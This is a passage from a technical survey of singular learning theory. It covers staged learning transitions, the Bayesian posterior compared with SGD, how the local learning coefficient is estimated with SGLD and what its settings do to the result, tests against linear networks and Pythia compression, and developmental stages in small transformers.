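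They also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a square to make it more likely to pass through several critical points. About a quarter of the 30 runs changed solution. In those runs, the loss stayed flat for long stretches, at values matching the critical points they had classified, and then dropped, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop. The next section explains the estimator, which returned impossible negative values at the most degenerate squares but still ranked them sensibly. In another experiment, they started 400 runs from posterior samples and found the same plateaus. The pattern of loss falling in steps while the LLC rises in steps became known as "opposing staircases".

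They propose from this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that "dynamical transitions encountered in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents". In a dynamical transition, the training run moves from near one critical point to near another. Its antecedent is a sample size at which the posterior switches between the same two solutions. The hypothesis can fail when a transition lowers both the loss and the LLC. If we ignore the constants, the posterior then favours the new solution at every sample size, so the transition has no antecedent.

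The evidence for it is weaker than the two halves of the paper suggest separately. Sampling confirmed the switch from pentagon to hexagon, but no training run made that move. Training runs did go from a square to a pentagon. The formula predicts that switch near 380 examples, which is inside the range where Chen and colleagues distrust the comparison. Most of the moves they saw in training start or end at a square, where the loss is not analytic, so Watanabe's theorem does not strictly apply and most of the LLCs are estimates. Their analysis of two of the moves was inconclusive.

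Some training runs with 1,000 examples moved from the pentagon to its variant with a positive bias. By the formula, the posterior would put more weight on the variant than on the pentagon only above roughly 1,600 examples, and by then it would put more weight on the hexagon than on either. This transition therefore has a Bayesian antecedent, but it happened in training at a sample size where the posterior would still put more weight on the original pentagon.

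Other groups have since used the same trade-off. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies it to agents that learn from reward. Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replaces loss, and rapid falls in regret come with rapid rises in the estimated LLC. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) applies the trade-off to grokking, the sudden late improvement on new data that a later section covers.

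### A Bayesian account of a copying head

No one has found the polygons in a language model. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for a component that does appear in language models, the previous-token head on which an induction head depends. The task isolates the copying step. A network with a single attention head receives a sequence of random tokens and must output, at each position, the token one place earlier, with the first position wrapping around to the last.

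Averaging over all the weights, rather than following them, gives a posterior over the attention pattern itself. The symmetry of the task then reduces the pattern to a mixture of two, uniform attention over the sequence and attention to the previous token only. The negative logarithm of this posterior plays the same role as the local free energy, because it accounts for how many weight settings produce each pattern. The Bayesian calculation selects a mechanism that is already readable, so interpreting a region of parameter space doesn't require inspecting the network afterwards.

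Standard attention uses the softmax function to turn its scores into positive weights that add up to one. With softmax, the negative log-posterior has two separate minima, one near uniform attention and one near copying. They are equally deep at about 300 training sequences, and beyond that the copying minimum is deeper, so the most probable pattern jumps to copying and the loss drops abruptly. Lavie and colleagues found a gradual change when they repeated the calculation on the same task for linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax that theorists often study. There the head first learns to attend to everything equally, which needs very few sequences, and then shifts smoothly towards copying.

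The theory also predicts where the jump occurs. For long sequences of length L, the threshold grows like L(log L)², so going from 25 to 50 tokens roughly triples the data required. Lavie and colleagues trained networks with Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each parameter. They also sampled parameters from a posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient descent. With both methods, the networks switched to copying close to the predicted threshold across a range of sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes.

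This is stronger evidence than the polygons provide that trained networks and posteriors can agree, because the runs that agree are ordinary training runs. The agreement holds under strong regularization and in a limit of very wide models. For linear attention, the comparison leaves out some Adam runs that got stuck in inferior local minima. With softmax, every run reached the best minimum. The calculation does not use a learning coefficient. The prior's penalty on a sharp attention pattern takes the place of λ log n, so the result supports Bayesian selection in general more than it supports SLT's formula.

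Lavie and colleagues conclude that in the softmax case nothing measurable in the network gives advance warning of the jump, and that the onset of copying is therefore intrinsically unpredictable from observation. This is worrying for monitoring. Their formula does predict the onset, but only for someone who knows the task's noise level, sequence length, vocabulary size and regularization.

Each point in the plots is a separate network, trained to the end on a different amount of data. The agreement therefore concerns where training finishes as the data set grows. It does not show how a network changes from step to step within a single run, which is mostly what interests developmental interpretability researchers.

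### Sample size is not training time

Murfet's caveat about carrying Bayesian predictions over to SGD applies here. A training run usually keeps the number of examples, n, fixed, so the posterior does not change during training. In the toy model, with 1,000 examples, the posterior favours the hexagon from the start. A network that is still at a pentagon at step 2,000 is there because training has not moved it away, not because there are too few examples.

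Chen and colleagues state that transitions in the posterior and transitions during SGD training need not be connected. The posterior can shift from one region to another even when a high barrier between them stops SGD from ever crossing. They still give a reason to expect the same solutions to appear in both, which is that the posterior concentrates around critical points and training slows down near them because the gradient is small. This doesn't show that training visits the solutions in the order in which the posterior prefers them.

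The deep linear network, introduced earlier as a case where λ is known exactly, is the best place to check, because its training also has an exact solution. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, summarizes the result, which Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli derived in 2013. Take two weight matrices and inputs scaled so that all their components are uncorrelated with equal variance. The correlation between inputs and outputs is a matrix, and its singular value decomposition splits it into independent modes, each with a strength s. If the initial weights line up with these modes and are balanced between the two layers, the network's coefficient a for each mode follows its own equation,

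τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale. The coefficient grows exponentially from near zero, then levels off at s. It reaches half its final value at about (τ/2s) · log(s/a₀), where a₀ is the starting value.

Suppose the strengths are 3, 2 and 1, τ is 1 and every coefficient starts at 10⁻⁶. The modes reach half strength at times 2.5, 3.6 and 6.9. The loss, half the sum of the squared errors, starts near 7 and falls to 2.5, then 0.5, then zero, with a flat stretch before each drop. Squaring the starting value, to 10⁻¹², roughly doubles the times to half strength.

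Neither n nor λ appears in that calculation, and the order of the steps depends only on the modes' strengths. A Bayesian comparing linear maps of rank 0, 1, 2 and 3 would also bring in the strongest mode first, because it reduces the loss by 4.5, compared with 2 and 0.5 for the others. The two orders agree for different reasons, since a stronger mode grows faster in training, while in the posterior it needs less data to outweigh its added complexity. Both orders depend on the data's correlations, so they would match here even if neither process influenced the other. This limits what a match between training stages and Bayesian transitions can prove in larger networks.

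The assumption about the initial weights is not essential. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that small weights first align with the modes while still negligible in size, and the network then learns the modes one after another. If ρ is the scale of the initial weights, training stays near each plateau for a time of order log(1/ρ), then moves to the next in a time that does not depend on ρ.

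### A plateau where the LLC does not exist

In a deep linear network, the plateaus are saddles, critical points from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. *The Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, by Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, starts from the known result that, under weak assumptions, such networks with squared loss have no local minima other than global ones, so any critical point with a loss above the minimum is a saddle. Experiments in *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) confirm this during SGD, where one or more curvatures of the loss change from negative to positive as a two-layer network learns each mode.

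The definition of the LLC, as Wang and Murfet state it, requires a point where no nearby parameter has lower loss. The smallest linear network, with one input, one hidden unit, one output and weights v and w, shows why the definition fails at a saddle. When the network should copy its input, the loss is ½(1 − vw)². *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (2026) shows that the minima form the two branches of the hyperbola vw = 1, the origin is a saddle, and gradient descent with very small steps follows hyperbolic paths from near the saddle to the minima. The loss is ½ at the origin and lower wherever v and w are small and have the same sign, which is half of any small disc around the origin. The volume in the definition therefore never drops below half the disc, so there is no exponent to measure.

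Levine posed this as an open problem, "Opposing staircases", in September 2026. The problem is to find the right local quantity at the saddle where the network has learned its k strongest modes, compute its value in the deep linear network, and prove or refute that it increases as the loss decreases. Levine suggests one candidate, a two-sided exponent that measures the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's loss, above or below.

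In the two-weight network, the loss near the origin differs from ½ by about |vw|, so the region is |vw| < ε, the cross from the previous section with ε in place of √ε. Its area on the square from −1 to 1 is 4ε(1 + log 1/ε), which gives an exponent of 1. At a minimum, the region is a band around the hyperbola whose width is proportional to √ε, so the exponent is ½. The candidate therefore decreases from 1 to ½ as the loss falls.

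The problem remains in larger networks. Near any saddle, the loss takes values both above and below the saddle's own, so the parameters with exactly the saddle's loss form a surface that separates the two regions. A band around that surface has a volume at least proportional to ε, so the two-sided exponent is at most 1. For 3×3 matrices and the three modes above, the exponent is at most 1 at each of the three saddles but equals 4.5 at the minimum. The two-sided exponent therefore cannot be the quantity that rises in Chen and colleagues' plots.

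Another option is to measure the set of parameters whose *output* is close to the saddle's output, as if the partly learned map were the truth. This removes the problem of descent directions, since no parameter can be closer than an exact match. For 3×3 matrices, the reduced-rank formula gives a coefficient of 3.5 before any mode is learned, 4 after one, and 4.5 after two or three. However, these coefficients describe a learner whose data come from the partly learned map. To use them to explain learning on the actual data, someone would have to show that they also govern the posterior for that data, or that they affect gradient descent.

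Levine also suggests running the standard LLC estimator along a simulated staircase, since the estimator returns a number at any parameter, whether or not that parameter is a saddle. No solution to the problem seems to have been published as of early December 2026.

Even less is certain about nonlinear networks. Levine cites a proof that two-layer networks also learn in stages, moving from saddle to saddle, when the target depends on only a few of the inputs. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have not yet established how these dynamics relate to the specialization of attention heads in realistic transformers. They add that test loss can change sharply without a sharp change in any component, so individual heads may change only gradually.

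### Does gradient descent sample the posterior?

If SGD drew its final parameters from the posterior, SLT would predict the outcome of training without any theory of plateaus. The argument that it does starts from an exact result about a parameter that drifts downhill on the loss while random noise of equal strength in every direction pushes it around. With the right scaling, the parameter's distribution converges to the posterior. SGLD is a practical version of this process. SGD also moves downhill with noise, but its noise comes from the choice of batch, is stronger in some directions than others, and varies with the parameter's position.

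Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, tested the idea on functions instead of parameters. They found that how often training ended at a given function correlated closely with that function's Bayesian probability.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to explain the "almost" with SLT. Earlier theory had treated each minimum as a bowl, which is wrong for singular models. They begin from how far the weights travel. A randomly drifting particle moves a distance proportional to √t in time t, but late in training the weights of a network move more slowly than that. Physicists see similar behaviour when a particle diffuses through a porous rock full of dead ends. In the analogy, the low-loss parameters are the pores and the LLC is the fractal dimension of the rock. The distance travelled should then grow like

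t^(d/2λ)

where d, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly the process spreads into the volume available to it. Their main theoretical result is that, if SGD settles down locally, its distribution is a tempered posterior, a posterior that raises the likelihood to some power. The power depends on λ and d, and reflects how easily SGD can reach each region. The version that Hennick and De Baerdemacker presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 restricts the claim to plain SGD and to a steady state "if it exists".

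Hennick and De Baerdemacker report that the power law fits small language models and image classifiers with an r² of at least 0.98, and that d never exceeds λ, as the theory requires. These results are weaker evidence about the LLC than they seem. The paper obtains d by fitting the slope of distance against time on logarithmic axes and multiplying it by 2λ, so the quality of the fit doesn't depend on λ. The inequality d ≤ λ then means only that the slope is at most ½, or that the weights move no faster than a randomly drifting particle. The slopes were between 0.32 and 0.49 for the language models. They were below 0.005 for the image models, so those networks were hardly moving.

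Their other experiment compares SGD with the posterior more directly. They trained many identical networks on "two moons", a synthetic set of points in two interlocking crescents, and used SGLD to approximate the posterior. SGD's solutions tended to have low LLCs. When they sorted the solutions into clusters, SGD favoured a different cluster from the posterior. After the correction for accessibility, the two distributions were nearly identical, with a KL divergence of 0.009. However, the correction includes a length scale, and they chose its value to make theory and experiment agree as closely as possible. With one adjustable number and only a handful of clusters, the close match is encouraging but not a strong test. The uncorrected results do show that SGD was not sampling the posterior, even on a toy problem.

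Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, goes further mathematically in the simpler case of equal noise in every direction. If the process starts at a perfect fit and the learning rate is very small, the parameters can only wander along the set of perfect fits. Larsson shows that the limiting motion, if it exists, is strongly biased towards parts of that set with a lower LLC.

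In the earlier example K = w₁²w₂⁴, the perfect fits form two crossing lines with LLCs of ½ and ¼. Noise makes a parameter on the line with LLC ½ jitter sideways within a narrow valley. The valley widens towards the crossing, leaving more room to jitter, so on average the noise pulls the parameter that way. The pull is inversely proportional to the distance to the crossing, and it becomes so strong that the parameter always arrives, moves over to the line with LLC ¼ and never returns. Every point on both lines fits perfectly, so the move does not depend on a difference in loss.

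This gives a reason, independent of Bayesian statistics, for noisy training to favour low LLCs among solutions of equal loss, but several gaps separate the argument from ordinary training. Larsson describes the candidate limit but does not prove that the process converges to it. The argument requires an analytic loss and does not extend directly to the uneven noise of real SGD. It concerns the loss on a fixed training set as the learning rate shrinks, while Watanabe's theorems concern the population loss as the sample grows, and Larsson lists the connection between them as an open problem. The argument also covers only movement at constant loss, where the LLC goes down. On the staircases, the loss falls while the estimated LLC rises, and there is still no comparable result about SGD for that case.

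## Measuring the local learning coefficient

Nobody knows how to calculate the LLC of a deep nonlinear network by algebra, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They perturb the trained parameters at random, in a way that favours low loss, and measure the average rise in loss. If many nearby parameters are almost as good as the trained ones, the perturbed parameters mostly stay among them and the average rise is small.

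### The estimator, step by step

Call the trained parameters w* and the average loss on n examples Lₙ. The samples come from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² )

The first term makes this a tempered posterior. The number β, the inverse temperature, is the power to which it raises the likelihood, and a β below one lets the samples reach higher losses. The second term is a quadratic restraint of strength γ, which keeps the samples from drifting away to a different solution. The estimate is

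λ̂ = nβ · ( average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*) )

SGLD draws the samples in small steps of the form

w ← w − (ε/2)·[ nβ·g + γ·(w − w*) ] + √ε·z

Here ε is the step size, g is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of m examples, and z is fresh noise, one standard normal number for every parameter. The whole procedure is short:

1. Start at w*.
2. Draw a batch, compute its loss and gradient, and record the loss.
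3. Take one SGLD step and go back to step 2, usually thousands of times.
4. Discard the early steps, the burn-in, during which the loss is still climbing from its value at w*.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract Lₙ(w*) and multiply by nβ.

The batch losses cost nothing extra, because computing g requires them anyway.

### Why β is 1/log n

Let F(β) be the free energy when the likelihood is raised to the power β. The volume argument that gave λ log n for the ordinary free energy applies again, with nβ in place of n:

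F(β) ≈ nβ·Lₙ(w*) + λ log(nβ)

The derivative of F with respect to β is exactly the average of n·Lₙ(w) over the tempered posterior, and the derivative of the right-hand side is n·Lₙ(w*) + λ/β. The average therefore exceeds n·Lₙ(w*) by about λ/β, and multiplying this excess by β gives an estimate of λ.

This derivation does not determine β. Watanabe chose β = 1/log n for the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion because the rise is then λ log n, so a single tempered average equals the free energy to leading order.

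The choice of β also affects an error left out of the derivation, which comes from the random difference between training loss and population loss. By Watanabe's theorem, as stated in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025), this difference adds about U·√(λβ/2) to the estimate, where U is a random number with mean zero whose typical size does not depend on n. With β = 1/log n, the error shrinks only as 1/√(log n). For λ = 100, it is about 1.9U with a million examples and still 1.3U with a trillion. A longer sampling run does not reduce it, because it depends on which examples are in the training set.

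The theorem covers a posterior on a bounded region, whereas the restraint is a Gaussian, which has no boundary. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the restrained posterior has the same coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but they have not worked out those conditions.

### Quadratic and quartic directions

Suppose the excess loss in one direction is ½hw², where h is the curvature. With exact sampling, w follows a bell curve with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The average excess loss is half of h times that variance, so the direction adds

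½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. This is close to ½ if nβh is much larger than γ, ¼ if the two are equal, and zero in a perfectly flat direction. A regular model with d sharply curved directions therefore gets d/2, as it should. The ratio γ/(nβ) acts as a threshold, and directions with much less curvature than that hardly count.

In a quartic direction, where the excess loss is w⁴, samples drawn without the restraint have a density proportional to exp(−nβw⁴), so the average of w⁴ is 1/(4nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives ¼, the correct exponent.

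The restraint distorts these answers by an amount that depends on the settings. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 and β = 1/log n for their large linear networks, which makes nβ about 72,400 with a million examples. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) used γ = 300 and nβ = 30 for language models. The formulas above give the following contributions.

| Excess loss in one direction | True exponent | Estimate, nβ = 72,400 and γ = 1 | Estimate, nβ = 30 and γ = 300 |
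|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, curvature 100 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Quadratic, curvature 10 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Quadratic, curvature 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Quartic, w⁴ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first setting recovers the theory. In the second, the curvature threshold is 10, and a quartic direction is practically indistinguishable from a flat one.

Even without a restraint, crossings cause an error that shrinks more slowly as nβ grows. For the cross K = a²b² on the square from −1 to 1, λ is ½, but the average that the estimator approximates is 0.31 when nβ is 30 and 0.42 when nβ is 72,400. The logarithmic factor in the volume law causes this shortfall, which shrinks only like 1/log(nβ).

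### What the settings do to the answer

A finite step size makes the samples spread too widely. In a quadratic direction, let a = nβh + γ be the total strength of the pull back towards w*. Steps of size ε multiply the variance by 1/(1 − εa/4). At εa = 1, the direction's contribution to the estimate is a third too high, and at εa = 4 the samples diverge.

Chains that are too short cause the opposite error. Every chain starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero, and after t steps its variance in each direction is about 1 − exp(−εat) of its final value. The steepest direction limits the step size, while the flattest direction that still matters determines how many steps the chain needs. If a varies by a factor of a thousand across directions, and the step size inflates the variance in the steepest direction by 11%, the flattest direction needs about 7,500 steps to come within 5% of its final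 variance.

For linear networks with 100 million parameters, Lau and colleagues took 50,000 steps of size 2×10⁻⁸. By the same formula, the chain spreads by only about 0.03 along a completely flat direction in that time, although the restraint alone would allow a spread of 1. So the chain's length limited the search more than γ did.

Lau and colleagues recommend extending the chain until the loss stops rising, since even a slow rise can mean the coefficient is seriously underestimated. To choose the step size, they calculate the probability that the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) would accept each SGLD step, and aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. MALA is an older sampler that uses the full data set and rejects some proposed steps to correct numerical error.

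Small batches make g noisy, and this noise adds to the noise that SGLD injects on purpose. The ratio of the unwanted variance to the intended variance is ε(nβ)²σ²/(4m), where σ² is the variance of a single example's gradient. Larger batches or smaller steps reduce this ratio. The baseline Lₙ(w*) also needs to be accurate, because the estimator multiplies any error in it by nβ. An error of 0.001 in the baseline shifts the estimate by 72 at the first setting in the table and by 0.03 at the second.

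Some runs return negative estimates, although no true LLC is negative. This happens if w* is not close to a local minimum, or if the chain moves into a region of lower loss. Shorter chains, smaller steps or a stronger restraint can hide the problem, but the chain may then explore too little. In their image-classifier experiments, Lau and colleagues removed such runs by hand, along with those that diverged.

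Other estimators avoid negative values by design. Watanabe's method samples at two temperatures and divides the difference in average summed loss by the difference in 1/β, so it does not require the loss at w*. With exact sampling, the average loss always falls as β rises, which keeps the result positive. Imai's method multiplies the variance of the summed loss across the samples by β². Takio and Suzuki found both less accurate than a third method, which subtracts the training loss of the Bayesian average from the tempered one. Their experiments used a normal distribution and a mixture of two Poisson distributions, so they do not show which method would work best on a neural network.

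### Checks against known answers

Furman and Lau first compared SGLD with MALA on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units, small enough for MALA to be practical. The estimates agreed at every data set size from 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the larger data sets.

They then generated random deep linear networks of up to 40 layers and 100 million parameters, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the learning coefficient. The estimates followed the formula closely at every scale, whether the chain started at the parameters that had generated the data or at those SGD had reached.

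Both experiments used labels without noise, so every example's gradient is zero at an exact fit and batch noise almost vanishes near w*. This does not hold when labels are noisy, as they are in text.

In a third experiment, Furman and Lau rescaled ReLU weights, which changes curvature without changing any prediction. The estimate stayed constant as they varied the scale over eight orders of magnitude. To get this result, they gave the sampler a separate step size for each group of weights, calculated from the known rescaling. In an ordinary network, the sampler would have to adapt these step sizes as it runs.

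They also ran a modified estimator during the training of a deep linear network, which is close to what Levine proposed for the open problem in the previous section. The estimate rose with each drop in loss. The true LLC does not exist at a saddle, so there was no exact value to check those estimates against.

The check on trained linear networks was flawed because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all the perfect fits, while Furman and Lau estimated the LLC at one perfect fit chosen at random, where the true value could be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this uncertainty by building each layer from a matrix of zeros and ones, with at most a single one in any row or column. The LLC of such a network follows from the ranks of the products of neighbouring layers. They then multiply the layers by random invertible matrices that cancel between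 neighbours, which makes the weights look ordinary without changing the LLC.

Hitchcock and Hoogland use two kinds of test point. They can generate "special" points, which are the most degenerate perfect fits, for networks of up to 100 million parameters. "Generic" points are usually less degenerate, but finding their exact LLC requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limits those tests to networks of about 10,000 parameters.

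Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on noisy data. Plain SGLD's average estimate was close to correct at special points only with step sizes at which many of its runs diverged. Two variants adapt the step size for each parameter, using the rules of the optimizers RMSProp and Adam. In the larger networks, their estimates were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version because its failures are easier to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump to impossible values and its losses spike, whereas the Adam version gets worse gradually.

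At generic points, however, plain SGLD was accurate and both adaptive samplers consistently overestimated the LLC, for reasons that Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. In the small networks where they could test both kinds of point, two samplers that use momentum performed best overall. The recommendation of RMSProp for large networks thus depends only on results at special points, and nobody knows which kind of point training usually reaches.

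No theorem guarantees that these estimates are accurate. Proofs that SGLD converges to the right distribution typically assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance from the starting point. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so this assumption fails with two or more layers, which is also when the model becomes singular. Hitchcock and Hoogland say that explaining why local sampling works is an open theoretical problem.

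Linear networks are also a limited test. At any perfect fit of a linear network, the LLC is half the local codimension of the set of perfect fits. In general, this value is only an upper bound. For example, a direction in which the loss grows quartically contributes ¼ instead of ½. The benchmark therefore doesn't include this kind of degeneracy, which the second setting in the table misses almost completely.

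### Compression in language models

The true LLC of a large transformer is unknown, so Urdshals and colleagues chose compressibility as an independent quantity that should vary with it. They chose it because a solution that occupies a large volume should still work when its weights are described less precisely.

Their theorem concerns a two-part code. A sender first transmits a description of the network's predictions, to some precision, and then the data encoded with those predictions. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a finite set of reference distributions, spaced so that every distribution the model can express lies within a KL divergence ε of one of them. A reference distribution that occupies a large share of parameter space gets a short code word, of length log(total volume / its volume). Finer spacing lengthens the first message but shortens the second, and the total is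 shortest when ε is proportional to 1/n. The volume law then gives an excess length with the same λ log n and log log n terms as the free energy, for a code that someone could in principle build. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the model can represent the true distribution exactly.

The step from this code to practical compression is less rigorous. Suppose we round each of d weights to a grid with spacing h. The little cube around a grid point has volume h^d. If we require this to be no larger than the volume of parameters within ε of the minimum, which is roughly ε^λ, each weight needs about

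(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

bits. But a cube with the right volume need not have the right shape. For K = (u+v)², with λ = ½ and d = 2, the formula asks for ¼·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. The good region is a thin diagonal strip, though, and a square fits inside it only if its side is about √ε, which takes twice as many bits. Ordinary rounding cannot exploit every degenerate direction.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the relation on Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. For each checkpoint, they rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5.

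Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed more values. Over a large part of training, the relation was close to linear, with an R² of at least 0.98, though these fits left out some checkpoints. A cruder rounding method gave worse fits.

Other kinds of compression agreed less well with the LLC. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of thinner ones, models with a higher LLC mostly had to keep more parameters, but the relation flattened for the largest model late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight did more damage at higher LLCs, as expected, while adding the same amount of noise to every weight gave no clear pattern. They also deleted attention heads at random and briefly retrained the models, but the loss curves were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

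The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because any other quantity that grows steadily during training would produce a similar line. In all but the smallest models, the estimated LLC rises smoothly with training, and plots of the number of values against training step look much like the plots against the LLC. A stronger test would compare models that have trained for equally long but differ in LLC.

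The sizes do not match the formula either. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so raising the LLC by 100 in a model with 6.9 billion weights should add about 10⁻⁸ bits per weight, too little to change the number of rounding values. The observed increase is much larger, and 0.5 is far from the small-ε limit in which the volume law holds. The experiment supports a link between compressibility and whatever the estimator measures, in the direction the theory predicts.

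### Rankings and absolute values

Urdshals and colleagues obtained LLCs in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and call these values unrealistic. The threshold in the table may partly explain them, since their settings ignore most directions with a curvature well below 10. They considered the principled choice, β = 1/log n, unsuitable for stable estimation at this scale, and in practice changing β changes the estimate. Another possible cause is that sampling chains leave the region where the model's predictions stay the same, as a later section reports for Pythia-1B.

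Most researchers therefore compare estimates with one another and ignore their absolute size. In the linear benchmark, the adaptive samplers ranked pairs of networks correctly at step sizes that were still too small to give accurate values. Lau and colleagues also checked a ranking they could predict. They trained networks of 1.9 million parameters on handwritten digits, some with SGD and some with entropy-SGD, an optimizer designed to minimize local free energy. All the estimates were around 1,000, and those for the entropy-SGD networks were lower, as expected.

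These comparisons use the same settings for every network, but they can still be unfair. If every curvature in a network becomes ten times larger between two checkpoints while the number of curved directions stays the same, the true LLC does not change. With γ = 300 and nβ = 30, however, a direction whose curvature rises from 10 to 100 adds 0.45 to the estimate instead of 0.25. A rising estimate can therefore mean that the network has fewer degenerate directions, or only that its existing curved directions have become steeper. Repeating the measurement at several values of γ and nβ would help to tell these apart, but it would not answer the objection, discussed in a later section, that the estimate does not settle to a limit.

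On a real language model, Hitchcock and Hoogland tested only whether LLC estimates are consistent. They tracked the LLCs of individual attention heads, a type of refined LLC explained in a later section, through the training of a small transformer. RMSProp sampling gave stable curves and plain SGLD did not, but the correct curves are unknown.

Each repetition takes little compute for a small model. Lau and colleagues needed less than 15 minutes of GPU time per deep linear network, even for those with 100 million parameters. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, a single estimate took about 3.5 hours on an H200 data-centre GPU, with four chains of only 100 steps each. Repeating that estimate at a hundred checkpoints would take about 350 GPU-hours for one choice of settings.

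## Stages of learning in small networks

Estimating the LLC at every saved checkpoint gives a curve over training time. Chen and colleagues found that this curve jumped when their toy network moved from one polygon to another. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried the same measurement on transformers, where nobody can list the solutions in advance. They divided each training run into stages using only the LLC curve, then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure within each stage.

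### Marking the boundaries

The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the LLC at each checkpoint, using the same sequence of batches and random noise every time, so that chance differences between checkpoints stay small.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the estimates.
3. Calculate its slope against the logarithm of the training step, because networks change more slowly as training goes on.
4. Mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero, or wherever it comes closest to zero and is below a chosen tolerance.

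In the Bayesian picture, the LLC should change when the posterior moves between solutions with different LLCs and stay constant otherwise. Hoogland and colleagues apply this reasoning to training by analogy. They also run the estimator at checkpoints that are not minima of the loss, where the LLC is undefined, and find that the values are stable if the restraint is strong enough.

The checkpoint spacing, smoothing, time scale and tolerance determine where the boundaries fall, but some boundaries depend on these choices more than others. A peak or trough in the curve has zero slope on any time scale. A shoulder, where a rise slows and then resumes, counts as a boundary only if the slope falls below the tolerance. In each of the two models that Hoogland and colleagues studied, two of the four boundaries are shoulders.

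### A small language model

The language model has two layers of eight attention heads, no MLPs, and about 3.4 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about five billion tokens of text. They chose this architecture because Olsson and colleagues had already found induction heads in models like it.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changes |
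|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common short sequences, starts using position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads develop |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads develop |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No change found |

By the end of LM1, the model's predictions were close to how often each token follows another in the training text. A network without attention could do the same. In LM2 the model began to depend on its positional embedding, a set of learned vectors that mark each token's place in the text. Setting these vectors to zero barely changed the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards.

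The induction circuit formed over three stages. The heads that later made it up began to use one another's output near the start of LM2, before their attention patterns measurably changed. Two first-layer heads attended more and more to the previous token during LM3 and LM4, and two second-layer heads became induction heads in LM4. In that stage the model also got better at predicting the 500th token of a text relative to the 50th, a sign that it was using the earlier text, which is called in-context learning.

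### Regression from examples

The second model learns a task with a known best answer. Each sequence has its own hidden vector t of four random numbers. The model receives eight pairs of an input x and an output y, where x is a vector of four random numbers and y is t·x plus noise with variance 0.125. It must predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. The model has two layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP, and 51,717 parameters in total. It trained for 500,000 steps without weight decay.

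| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Answers close to zero, whatever the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Infers t from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many weights near the output shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The shrinking spreads to earlier layers |
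| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No change found |

Without using the examples, the model does best by always predicting zero, which gives an expected squared error of 4.125. The model learns this first, much as the language model first learned which token usually follows which.

The ends of LR1 and LR2 are clear in the loss curve, but the later boundaries are not. From step 40,000 to step 320,000, the loss falls by only 0.12, while the estimated LLC falls by 56. The rise in the estimated LLC during LR5 may be noise, because repeated estimates for this model differ by about 4.2. None of the language model's boundaries is as clear in the loss as the ends of LR1 and LR2.

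### Why the LLC sometimes falls

The LLC falls in LM3, LR3 and LR4. Hoogland and colleagues do not know why it falls in LM3, where the drop is small. For the regression model, they suggest that layer normalization may explain the fall. This operation rescales each vector to a standard size, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. In LR3 and LR4, many of these weights go to zero. If the bias for an entry is also zero, the later weights that multiply this entry can take any value without affecting the output.

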